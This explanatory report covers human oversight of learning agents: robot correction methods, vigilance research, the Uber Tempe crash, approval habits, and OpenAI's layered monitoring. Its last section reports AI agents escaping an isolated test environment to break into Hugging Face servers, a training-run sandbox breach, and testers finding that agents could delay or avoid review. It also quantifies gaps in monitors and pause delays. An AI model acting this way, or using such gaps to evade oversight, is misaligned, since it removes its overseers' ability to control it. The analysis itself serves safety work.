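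The operator then records 20 to 30 successful demonstrations in a demonstration buffer. Once the robot starts practising, its own experience goes into a separate replay buffer. The learning method is off-policy, so it can learn from both, and it draws half of every training batch from each.

While the robot practises, the operator watches with one hand on a SpaceMouse, a knob that they push, tilt and twist to move the arm. While they are using the knob, their commands replace the policy's. They may intervene several times during one attempt. The system stores the steps under human control in both buffers and the robot's own steps only in the replay buffer.

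Storing corrections in both buffers gives them extra weight. Suppose the demonstration buffer holds 2,500 demonstrated steps and 500 corrected ones, and the replay buffer holds 30,000 steps, including the same 500. The learner then draws each corrected step 11 times as often as each of the robot's own steps.

Like Safe-Sarsa, HIL-SERL stores the action the robot carried out, and each update values the next state by what the agent's own policy would do there. No theorem covers HIL-SERL's neural networks, but the robot has little reason to avoid the operator because it receives no penalty for a takeover. The more likely problem is that a robot whose operator keeps rescuing it can overrate the situations that lead to a rescue, much as some HACO agents learned to drive at the edge of the simulated road. Luo, Xu and colleagues advise against repeated long takeovers that finish the task, especially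 early in training, because they inflate the value estimates.

The table shows some of the results. The imitation policies learned from the same amount of human data, without reinforcement learning.

| Task | Training time | Success by imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Fitting a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 79% | 100% |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
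| Assembling a car dashboard with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% |

Across all tasks, imitation averaged 49.7%. The HIL-SERL policies were also faster, taking 5.4 seconds on average where the imitation policies took 9.6.

The operator stepped in often at the start and less often as the robot improved. The falling intervention rate is partly evidence that the robot needs less help. But Luo, Xu and colleagues describe cutting back on interventions as part of the training procedure, so the rate also reflects the operator's decision to let the robot try on its own.

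### Limits on force

A gripper can crush a connector in a few milliseconds, before an operator can react, so HIL-SERL relies on a low-level controller to limit the force in tasks that involve contact. The arm behaves as if a spring joined it to a target position, and the pull grows with the distance between them. The policy chooses the target, but the controller limits how far the target can be from the arm, whether or not the operator is paying attention. With a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre and a limit of 5 millimetres, for example, the spring pulls with at most 10 newtons, about the weight of one kilogram.

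Luo, Xu and colleagues wanted a controller safe enough for the robot to explore with random actions. The robot can try almost anything within the controller's limits. These limits suit a task like gently pushing a card into a slot, but they would not protect a person's eye or a full glass of water, because a force of 10 newtons can easily harm the eye or knock over the glass.

The fastest movements get less protection. In the Jenga task, the policy commands forces directly, without the spring. The researchers considered live corrections impractical there, so they gave none and started training from 30 demonstrations instead. The set-up itself had to make mistakes harmless, and toppling the tower does no damage.

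### Learning from the operator's objection

HIL-SERL learns from what the operator did but makes no direct use of the fact that they objected to what the robot was doing. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, store both actions at each takeover. They label the person's action as preferred and the robot's proposal as rejected, and training moves the policy towards the first and away from the second. The strength of this pull depends on the situation, and its target is

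β = σ(Q(s, a_p) − Q(s, ã))

where a_p is the person's action, ã is an action drawn from the current policy, Q is the agent's own value estimate and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. If the agent values the person's action 1 point higher than its own, the target is 0.73. If it values both equally, the target is 0.5, and if it values the person's action 1 point lower, 0.27.

This allows the robot to improve on clumsy corrections. But it also weakens a correction when the robot overestimates the value of a dangerous action, which is when the correction matters most.

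Mo and colleagues tested the method on a Franka arm that had to press a bell from above, push a ball and move a sandbag. The success rates were 100% for the bell, 70% for the ball and 68% for the sandbag, compared with 98%, 36% and 16% for HIL-SERL and 0%, 6% and 4% for HACO, which had learned to drive in simulation without a task reward.

In another test, the operators moved the sandbag arm away from unsafe regions instead of towards a good path. OHP-RL's success rate fell from 68% to 52%. The success rate of SiLRI, which imitates corrections more closely, fell from 66% to 30%. An operator who only keeps a robot safe gives it less to learn from than one who also teaches it the task.

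*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also treats a takeover as a rejection and lowers the estimated value of up to ten steps before it. A second component, the "human action fence", trains the policy to stay close to what people did in similar situations, but does not block actions on the arm. The robot reached 90% success within 18 to 63 minutes on five tasks, with final success rates between 91.7% and 100%. The fence helped on four tasks, but staying close to human behaviour can prevent a robot from finding a better way to do the job. On gear assembly, removing the fence raised success from 95% to 100%, and episodes took about half as long.

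### Late corrections and early ones

Taking over a humanoid robot is much harder than nudging a robot arm. In *ROVE* (2026), a supervisor pauses the robot when it seems about to fail. A second operator, wearing a headset and a motion-capture system, copies the robot's pose as closely as possible before taking control. Even skilled operators hesitate at first or pull the hand back while they adjust. The researchers therefore split each episode into the robot's own attempt, the operator's adaptation and the recovery, without assuming that everything the operator did was right.

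A policy trained to imitate all the human steps, as in HG-DAgger, did worse than one trained on the original demonstrations alone, and it often hesitated as the operators had. ROVE instead learns which parts of the record led to good outcomes. Over three rounds of practice and correction, its success rate rose from 45% to 80% at wiping a whiteboard (9 and 16 of 20 trials) and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster (17 and 26 of 30).

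ROVE places the penalty at the end of the adaptation stage. In a variant with a longer planning horizon, moving it to the moment of takeover was associated with a success rate of 50% instead of 65%. A log that records only when control changed hands would not show where the adaptation stage ended, which is where the better-performing version places the penalty.

The pause is possible because the robot stands still while it works. A walking humanoid may fall if someone pauses it mid-stride, and *ROVE* leaves locomotion, and the safety of intervening during it, to future work. Training between rounds happens offline, so the policy does not change while the robot is moving.

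In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) try to let the operator correct a robot arm before it errs. The operator wears a headset that draws the arm's planned path in the real workspace, as *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* drew the paths of simulated cars on a screen. Each plan covers 30 steps at 20 steps a second, so the operator sees 1.5 seconds ahead, and the system replaces the plan every half second. An operator who needs a second to react has enough time if the danger appears late in the plan, but will probably be too late if a new plan contains a bad movement in its first half second.

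During a human takeover, the system keeps computing the policy's planned actions and pairs each rejected plan with the movement that followed. Compared with HG-DAgger trained on ordinary corrections, training on these pairs raised average success from 44.0% to 70.3% for one type of policy and from 57.8% to 76.9% for another. Each policy learned from only five correction episodes.

When the robot simply imitated the corrections, early ones worked better than late ones on two tasks, worse on one and equally well on the fourth. Early corrections helped on all four tasks when the training also used the rejected plans. Policies trained on early corrections also made about a tenth as many unnecessary recovery movements. The experiment measured the trained robot's performance and did not count the mishaps that the preview prevented. The policy also stayed fixed while the operators corrected it,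 so it was not exploring in the sense of learning from each attempt.

### Replacing the operator's takeovers

Much of an operator's work consists of freeing a robot that is stuck. *UniIntervene* automates this with a model that estimates the robot's progress, V, from 0 at the start of the task to 1 at completion. It then calculates a risk score over the last K steps:

R = (1 − V) Σ γᵢ (ε − ΔVᵢ)

Here ΔVᵢ is the change in V at each step, ε is the progress the designers expect per step, and γᵢ gives older steps less weight. Without that weighting, a robot stuck at V = 0.3 for ten steps, with ε = 0.02, scores 0.7 × 10 × 0.02 = 0.14. A robot that progresses exactly as expected scores 0. When the score is high enough, the program looks up a promising state that followed a similar difficulty in an earlier episode, and a recovery policy steers the arm towards it.

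This score detects stalling, so it can miss danger. A robot that forces a memory card into its slot at a bad angle may seem to be progressing well until the card breaks.

Across five tasks, adding UniIntervene to HIL-SERL raised average success from 81% to 88% and cut the share of steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6%. The paper advertises these changes as an 8.6% gain in success and a 57% reduction in human control. The 8.6% is a relative gain and amounts to seven more successes in 100 test episodes, which could well be chance. The paper also says that people remain important for rare, unsafe or unfamiliar failures, so the model takes over routine corrections and leaves people the cases that could become catastrophic.

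Its successor, *UniIntervene++*, learns during training which of several controllers to use. It can let the robot's policy act, guide the arm back to a demonstrated path, or run a program of scripted movements such as opening the gripper and trying again. Good assistance can hide whether the robot has learned anything, so the system periodically withdraws it. Later unassisted periods are longer if the robot does well, and shorter if it strays too far or someone has to step in for safety. A person can override all the controllers at any time.

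Success averaged 89.67%, and people controlled only 0.77% of steps. In the USB task, they controlled 0.96% of steps, or about 17 seconds in 29 minutes. But automated or human help covered 56% of steps on average, so the robot was far from independent. When the researchers removed the scripted program and relied on the other controllers, success fell to zero on both tasks they tried. The 0.77% excludes the work of preparing that program and the time someone spends watching in case an override is needed. According to the paper, most human takeovers came early in training, when the policy might enter unsafe states.

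### Cooling plants

People overseeing a cooling plant have more time to intervene than those overseeing a robot arm, because temperatures take minutes to change. Google's first learned system for data-centre cooling, from 2016, only recommended settings, and operators decided whether to apply them. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, a DeepMind article (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018), describes its successor, which operators supervise without approving each action. Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and applies the best one that satisfies the safety constraints.

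The AI system that controls the data centre's cooling checks its choice against constraints that the operators wrote, and the local controller checks it again against its own list. Operators can leave AI control at any time, and the plant then returns to its ordinary rules. This fallback is much better than shutting the cooling down, since the data centre would soon overheat.

The system also discards any action whose outcome it cannot predict with confidence. This rules out much of an agent's normal exploration, because the uncertain actions are the ones it could learn most from. Google narrowed the permitted operating range as well, accepting smaller savings to make the system more reliable. Even so, energy savings rose from about 12% at the start to about 30% after nine months.

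Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, applied the approach at two commercial sites run with equipment from Trane Technologies and measured savings of about 9% and 13%. The existing controllers had rarely varied their settings, so past records held little information about other settings. An agent with such records must either try new settings on a working plant or stay close to the old controller's choices.

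Some newer deployments keep exploration away from the live plant. Meta trains its controller in a simulator (*Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization*, 2024), and Zhan and colleagues train theirs on historical logs (*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). In about 2,000 hours of tests at a working data centre, the controller trained on logs saved 14–21% of cooling energy without violating any safety or operating constraint.

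Zhan and colleagues' result is unusual because it includes a count of violations, so the rule of three applies. If every hour carried the same risk, 2,000 hours without a violation would rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about one violation every 670 hours, or one every four weeks. About 13 violations in a year of continuous operation would still be consistent with that record.

### What the trials count

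None of the robot papers gives a comparable count. Luo, Xu and colleagues report that a computer started up after their robot had assembled parts of its motherboard, which they take as a sign that training had not damaged the components. This is good evidence about that computer, but it does not show how often the operator or the force limit prevented damage.

The learning methods mostly ignore harm too. HIL-SERL's classifier gives the same zero for a broken card as for one that the robot failed to insert in time. Luo, Wang and colleagues go further than most by asking operators to mark states from which the robot cannot recover. But they give each of these states the value

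F = −c (1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(h−1))

where c is the ordinary cost of a step and h is the number of steps considered. This is what the robot would lose by wandering about for the same time without finishing. A snapped plug and one that has rolled out of reach therefore count as equally bad. The marks would be a useful record of failures if researchers published them, but the paper's measures are success, intervention rate and episode length.

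Success rates depend heavily on who runs the experiment. The table shows how HIL-SERL performed in five papers, averaged over each paper's tasks.

| Paper | Tasks | HIL-SERL | The paper's new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo, Xu and colleagues | 12 | 100% | HIL-SERL itself |
| *UniIntervene++* | 5 | 84% | 90% |
| *UniIntervene* | 5 | 81% | 88% |
| Mo and colleagues | 3 | 50% | 79% |
| Luo, Wang and colleagues | 5 | 5% | 96% |

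The tasks, robots and training budgets differ, so the figures do not show that anyone made a mistake. But each team knows its own method best, and a company could not predict from these papers whether HIL-SERL would succeed nearly always or almost never on a new task.

Intervention rates also vary. In whiteboard wiping with HIL-SERL, people controlled 30.5% of steps in *UniIntervene* and 63.1% in *UniIntervene++*, although the two papers come from the same laboratory and use the same model of arm. Some operators may step in sooner than others. A low rate can mean that the robot behaved well, or that the operator tolerated or missed its mistakes.

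To measure how much the operator adds to safety beyond the force limits, researchers would have to run the same robot with the limits alone and count the damage. The closest test, in *UniIntervene++*, removed both human and automated help on two tasks. The robot learned neither task, and the paper reports only its success rate of zero.

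## Studies of the overseer: attention, timing and the quality of corrections

The robot trials record how often operators stepped in, but not how often they should have. An engineer assessing an operator as a safety component would want to know how often the operator misses a danger, how quickly they react and whether their reaction helps. Researchers have measured all three in people, though mostly in settings that differ from reinforcement learning.

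### Watching for rare events

In 1948, Norman Mackworth published the first major laboratory study of long watches. In one of his tests, the Mackworth clock, a pointer moves round a dial in steps, and people have to report its occasional double steps. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, recount that people missed more signals as the watch went on, with a clear decline in detection after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

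Much of the decline in vigilance comes early. According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, a paper on recognising lapses from brain activity, the decline typically appears within 20 to 35 minutes, and half of it occurs in the first 15. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, a study of air traffic controllers, cites an experiment in which detection fell by 15% over 30 minutes of a monotonous task. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but its cause is still in dispute. Overseers often work for longer than these periods. The person who trained the HACO driving agent watched for about 50 minutes, and the Atari overseers blocked actions for about 4.5 hours.

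Signal detection theory separates some of the possible causes. It assumes that each event gives the observer a noisy impression of danger, and that the observer responds when the impression exceeds a threshold called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions of dangerous and harmless events, measured in standard deviations. Suppose an overseer starts with a d′ of 2.5 and a criterion one standard deviation above the harmless average. The table shows three changes that have almost the same effect on detection.

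| Overseer's condition | Dangerous actions caught | Harmless actions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 93% | 16% |
| More reluctant to respond (criterion rises by 0.5) | 84% | 7% |
| Less able to tell danger from harmless activity (d′ falls to 2.0) | 84% | 16% |
| Not looking 10% of the time | 84% | 14% |

In each case the miss rate rises from 7% to 16%, and the chance of catching ten dangerous actions in a row falls from about 50% to less than 20%, but the remedies differ. An overseer who is reluctant to intervene may need to be told that unnecessary interventions do little harm. One who can't tell dangerous actions from safe ones needs a better display or more time, and one who has stopped watching needs a reason to pay attention again.

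Researchers have argued since the 1960s about whether people miss more events over time because they become less sensitive to them or more reluctant to respond. Klein and Feltmate describe an early view that reluctance explains most misses when events come slowly, and that sensitivity falls more when they come fast. More recently, researchers have doubted that sensitivity falls much at all. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports an argument that much of the decline is a shift in people's willingness to respond. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that detection rates alone cannot settle the question, and that common tests produce too few false alarms for reliable estimates of sensitivity and willingness to respond. Anyone assessing an overseer should therefore count false alarms as well as correct detections.

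Overseers are also more likely to miss dangers that are rare. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate discuss, targets made up between 2% and 36% of events. People caught more targets when targets were common, but they also raised more false alarms, so they had become readier to respond. A learning agent makes fewer dangerous proposals as it improves, which tends to make its overseer less ready to respond. In the Atari game Pong, dangerous observations fell from about one in 166 to one in 100,000. Even the first rate is lower than the experiment's minimum of one in 50.

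The percentages above may not apply to people overseeing an agent, because laboratory tests differ from that work. A double step of the pointer is over in a moment and has no consequences, while a person watching a robot can often see trouble developing. It would still be unwise to assume that an overseer's attention holds steady.

### Relying on automation that seldom fails

People also watch an automated system less closely when it rarely goes wrong, which psychologists call automation complacency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reviews the research. Drawing partly on a 2010 paper by Parasuraman and Manzey, it cites evidence of complacency in simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. Complacency is weaker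 in simple tasks, and people are worse at detecting failures in systems that fail less often. As an agent becomes safer on average, its overseer can therefore become less likely to catch the remaining failures.

On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo that Uber's self-driving division had fitted with its own experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. A paid operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The crash shows what can happen when a company makes a person the last protection against an unfinished system, but it is not evidence about exploration, because the car was not a reinforcement learner.

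| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | First detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Reclassifies her repeatedly as an unknown object, a vehicle or a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
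| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and begins a one-second suppression of braking | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Begins to steer |
| 0 | Hits the pedestrian at about 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

Each time the software changed the pedestrian's classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it never predicted correctly that she was crossing. Uber had added the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The company relied on the operator during that second, but the car did not alert her when it began. After that second, if the permitted braking could not prevent a collision, the car would slow only gradually, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

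The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. It names her distraction as the probable cause and calls prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

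The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, had never received a reprimand and had earned a performance award, so nothing in her record suggested a problem. By the rule of three, 73 trips without a crash, even if independent, would rule out only a crash risk above about 4% per trip. The car had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos, and the investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked hers. Uber examined some videos between April 2017 and February 2018, usually after someone reported a possible violation, and found 18 operators breaking its phone policy.

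Other decisions by Uber had left the operator as almost the only safeguard. About five months before the crash, the company stopped putting a second operator in each car, reasoning that a new tablet made it easier for one person to record events. It also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritize competing commands. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, which assumed ideal sensors, the emergency braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, without any response from the driver.

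### Actions that pass before a takeover

Even an attentive person needs time to take over. About 19 minutes before the Tempe crash, the car warned the same operator that its driving system was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. This is only one response, and reaction times may differ elsewhere.

If an agent takes ten actions a second and a person needs 2.5 seconds to take over, the agent takes 25 actions before the person has control. If each action has a 1% chance of causing irreversible damage once the agent has gone wrong, the chance of damage before the takeover is complete is 1 − 0.99^25, or about 22%. The headset that previews an arm's next 1.5 seconds would still leave this operator one second short, and the arm would take 20 steps in that second.

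Delay can also cause the wrong action to be blamed, as seems to have happened with HACO's flat takeover penalty. A log should therefore include the steps before each takeover, so that engineers can look for the action that prompted it.

### When people correct a robot, and how well

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied human corrections. Eight people who already knew how to control robots remotely each supervised three simulated tasks while the robot learned with HIL-SERL. People controlled the robot for about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 steps in the 24 training runs. To judge the quality of each action, the researchers trained a separate policy for each task and used its value function, which estimates how close the robot is to success.

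By this measure, the robot's current action was about as good just before a takeover as at other times, but its recent progress had usually stalled or reversed. The researchers built a model that predicts a takeover when the estimated value has fallen by more than a set amount over nine steps. On held-out data, it predicted 61% of the steps at which people intervened, compared with 45% for a model based on the quality of the current action. But only 17.5% of its predictions were right, which leaves much of people's timing unexplained. Participants were supposed to intervene when they judged the robot unsuccessful or too slow, which may account for part of the pattern.

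An overseer who waits for a robot to get stuck may miss danger, such as an arm moving smoothly towards someone's hand, and so may UniIntervene's risk score. The study does not test this, since its tasks involved lifting, placing and fitting simulated objects and posed no hazards.

The corrections were often poor. The human action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of cases. Teegavarapu and colleagues also scored each whole takeover by the robot's progress towards its goal per step. If a person uses 20 steps to bring the robot from 100 steps away to 90, the score is 10/20, or 0.5. A score of 1 is roughly expert speed. 83% of takeovers scored below 1, and 30.1% scored below 0 because they left the robot further from its goal.

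People did better when they demonstrated a whole task than when they took over to correct the robot. After a typical demonstrated action, the robot needed an estimated 1.91 times as many steps to finish as after the best action, compared with 3.16 times after a typical corrective action. This may be because a takeover starts from whatever awkward position the robot has reached. The estimates may also make people's actions look worse than they were, because the value function reflects one learned way of doing each task and could undervalue another that works just as well.

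Methods that copy corrections, such as HG-DAgger, inherit these faults. If the human's action is better than the robot's in 60% of corrections, then in the other 40% copying replaces the robot's action with one that is no better. Copying can still help if the good corrections gain more than the bad ones lose, but it becomes less useful as the robot becomes more skilled than the person correcting it. Even good corrections can conflict with what the robot has learned. If a person grasps an object from the left when the robot has learned to grasp it from the right, a policy that averages the two may reach for the middle.

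In tests with simulated overseers, HG-DAgger was competitive when the overseer always succeeded but fell behind as the overseer's success rate dropped. The weakest group of overseers succeeded between 42% and 58% of the time, depending on the task. When four real people supervised 48 training runs, HG-DAgger made some progress but finished behind the study's new method, Q-OIL. HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed.

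Q-OIL gives the robot a small bonus for each step under human control, which encourages it to explore where people have led it. A separate value estimate keeps this bonus from spreading to the steps before a takeover. Otherwise, the robot would learn to value the mistakes that lead a person to take over, as some HACO agents did at the edge of the road.

The study also casts doubt on experiments that use a program as the overseer. A program that intervened at random made HIL-SERL look better, while one that responded to poor individual actions favoured HG-DAgger. Only the program that intervened when progress stalled ranked all six methods in the same order as the real people did. The EGPO driving experiments used a trained policy that intervened when the agent's current action looked unlikely, so their comparisons might differ with human overseers.

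### Approval habits

A person who approves an agent's commands may have to do so hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the source of the earlier figures on Claude Code, also reports why people interrupt the agent. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much in 17%, and because they had enough help to carry on alone in 7%. Preventing harm isn't among the common reasons listed, although some corrections may have prevented it. Claude assigned the reasons, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the conversations by hand.

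A rising interruption rate is therefore weak evidence that experienced users are guarding against danger. A falling rate is as ambiguous here as it was in the robot trials. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

People are also less involved in harder work. On Anthropic's public API, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. It estimates that 0.8% of tool calls, about 8,000 of the roughly one million in its sample, are irreversible. Those calls matter most for preventing catastrophes, but the overall figures do not show how many of them a person reviewed.

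According to Resilient Cyber, users approve 93% of permission requests. This rate alone doesn't show how carefully they review them. Suppose ten of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A careful reviewer could approve 93% by rejecting all ten, along with 60 harmless requests that were unnecessary or mistaken. An inattentive reviewer could approve the same share by rejecting 70 at random, but would catch only 0.7 of the dangerous ones on average. To tell the two reviewers apart, researchers would have to know which requests were dangerous, for example by inserting some themselves.

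The software developer Simon Willison argues that asking people to click "OK" every few steps clearly won't produce safe behaviour. He prefers Claude Code's auto mode, in which software decides what to allow, but notes that it would still have failed to prevent the dangerous action in 11% of cases. At that rate, if misses are independent, the chance of stopping ten dangerous actions in a row is 31%.

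### Remedies

Breaks are among the best-supported remedies. Mackworth found that half an hour's rest, or even a telephone call, could reduce or eliminate the decline in detection. In another early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced it. After the Tempe crash, Uber limited operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a compulsory break after two. That may help with fatigue, but two hours is several times longer than attention typically takes to decline in the laboratory.

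Mackworth found that telling people to concentrate had no effect. Uber already required its operators to keep their hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake. Feedback on performance helped in Mackworth's experiments, but an overseer seldom gets any, because nobody points out a danger that both the overseer and the software missed.

Inserted test events can supply that feedback. A program could occasionally show the overseer a dangerous proposal that it would never carry out, then report whether the overseer caught it. This would also make targets more common, which in the laboratory made people readier to respond but increased false alarms. The test results would give a direct estimate of the miss rate. Catching 300 independent test events in a row would support a claim that the overseer misses fewer than 1% of events like them, but it would be weak evidence about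 dangers the designers had not thought to insert.

Gaze alarms respond when the overseer isn't looking. Uber's later cars sound a chime and notify a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds, and the exact delay matters. In Tempe, the operator looked down six seconds before impact. Full braking would have stopped the car in about 21 metres, a distance it was covering in 1.1 seconds, so braking had to start at least 1.1 seconds before impact. An alarm after three seconds would have left her about 1.9 seconds to look up and brake, but an alarm after five seconds would have sounded only when she was looking up anyway. A three-second alarm would also have sounded earlier in the drive, since seven of her glances in the last three minutes lasted at least that long. But a gaze alarm can't detect an operator who is looking at the road and thinking about something else.

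Uber also brought back the second operator. If two people each miss 10% of dangers independently, together they will miss only 1%. If half of each person's misses have a shared cause, such as darkness or a misleading display, together they will miss about 5%. Two people who trust the automation, or each other, may do even worse. The NTSB concludes that the second operator and the gaze alarms begin to address the problem, but it had no trial comparing cars with and without these measures.

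Slowing the machine gives people more time to react. Uber cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph. With a takeover time of 2.5 seconds and full braking, this shortens the stopping distance from about 73 metres to 35. This is harder to do with a robot that learns by practice. An agent that normally acts ten times a second would have to run 25 times slower to take only one action in 2.5 seconds. HIL-SERL's 1.5 hours of training on the memory card would then take more than 37 hours, and someone would have to stay alert throughout.

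## Field records: overseeing large training runs at AI companies

A company can't slow the training of a large language model enough for a person to follow every step. In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks with 64 attempts at each, 50 tool calls per attempt would make 3.2 million calls. At ten seconds per call, one person would need almost 8,900 hours to check them, or more than four years of full-time work.

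AI companies therefore use monitors to scan the agents' activity, and overseers review only what the monitors flag instead of watching for danger themselves. Overseers won't see a danger that the monitors miss, and even when the monitors catch one, the harm depends on how quickly someone stops it.

OpenAI expanded its monitoring after its agents escaped an isolated test environment in July 2026 and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The escape began during cybersecurity evaluations that OpenAI was running without monitors for misaligned behaviour, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026). Misaligned behaviour is conduct the company does not intend, such as deceiving people or acting without authorisation. OpenAI described the expanded system on 29 October in *How we detect frontier model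 misalignment* (2026). The company produced all the performance figures itself.

### OpenAI's layered system

The system first runs checks that need little computing power on a lot of activity, then uses more computing power on the cases that look suspicious. The table is based on NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* (2026).

| Layer | What it examines | What it does |
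|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | Patterns in the model's internal activity | Flag anything that might be a concern |
| Model reviewer | Recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Looks for deception, unauthorised actions and manipulated evaluations |
| Investigating agent | The agent's available transcripts and the purpose of the task | Reconstructs events, running code in isolation if necessary |
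| Automated investigation | Network logs, system data and earlier incidents, compared with the transcript | Decides whether to alert a person |

Activation probes are small classifiers that read the numbers a neural network computes as it writes. OpenAI tunes them to catch as many cases as possible, even though this causes more false alarms. It is still evaluating whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also sends a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag to the model reviewer.

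The random sample is useful for finding failures that recur. If the probes miss a certain kind of misconduct every time, the chance that the sample includes at least one case exceeds 50% after 14 occurrences and 95% after 59. But a single catastrophic act that the probes miss has a 95% chance of going unreviewed.

The sample doesn't protect the largest training runs. Frontier reinforcement-learning runs, which train the most capable models, skip the probes and go straight to the model reviewer. So does the internal traffic of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity. In August OpenAI described the probes as the first stage for training runs too, so the design appears to have changed within ten weeks.

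Each later layer reduces false alarms but can also dismiss a real danger. Suppose a day of training produces a million stretches of activity, ten of them dangerous. If the reviewer flags 2% of the harmless ones, that is about 20,000 false alarms. If the investigating agent dismisses 95% of these and the automated investigation dismisses 99% of the rest, about ten false alarms reach a person. But if each of the three layers also wrongly dismisses 5% of the dangerous cases it sees, a dangerous case has about an 86% chance (0.95³) of reaching a person, and the chance that all ten do is about 21%.

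Comparing the transcript with network logs can reveal outside connections that the agent left out of its written reasoning.

The monitoring takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored (the computation models do to produce their output), with large differences between workloads.

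In frontier training runs, the reviewer examines an agent's activity at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. An agent can do a lot in one long turn, and OpenAI is moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart.

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, tested the version in use before 21 July. Diario TI reports that they found some activity had escaped review and that agents could delay or avoid review. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses and is still working on one. The testers call the exercise a pilot and did not evaluate the later changes.

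### Thirty minutes to rule out an alarm

In its August post, OpenAI also says it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

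Under this rule, staff who are still unsure after half an hour should pause the run. But if nobody answers the page, the agent keeps running. In October, according to Diario TI, OpenAI was still building a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. NDTV Profit reports that some critical alerts can already pause a workload automatically.

An agent that makes a tool call every ten seconds can make 360 calls during the two half-hours before anyone has to stop it. The first half-hour begins only when the system detects the activity, so any wait for the next check adds to the hour. Blocking could prevent the first harmful call, but under this arrangement people can at best prevent later ones. The sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agent works, has to contain the damage until someone stops the agent.

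False alarms limit how much of the system can page staff. If 500 workloads each raised one false critical alert every ten days, staff would receive 50 a day, and clearing them at 30 minutes each would take 25 hours of work a day. Diario TI reports that OpenAI therefore pages staff around the clock only for frontier training. Alerts from most other traffic go out during working hours, and paging for internal Codex traffic is switched off.

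### The training run of 20 September

On 20 September 2026, an agent in a training run reached an outside service from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet. The monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, while the run was still under way, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* (2026).

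This is better evidence than a planned test, because the monitors had to detect a live breach without being given its details in advance. The response was also quick for a Sunday. Under the paging rules OpenAI described in October, an alert from most other workloads would have waited until Monday.

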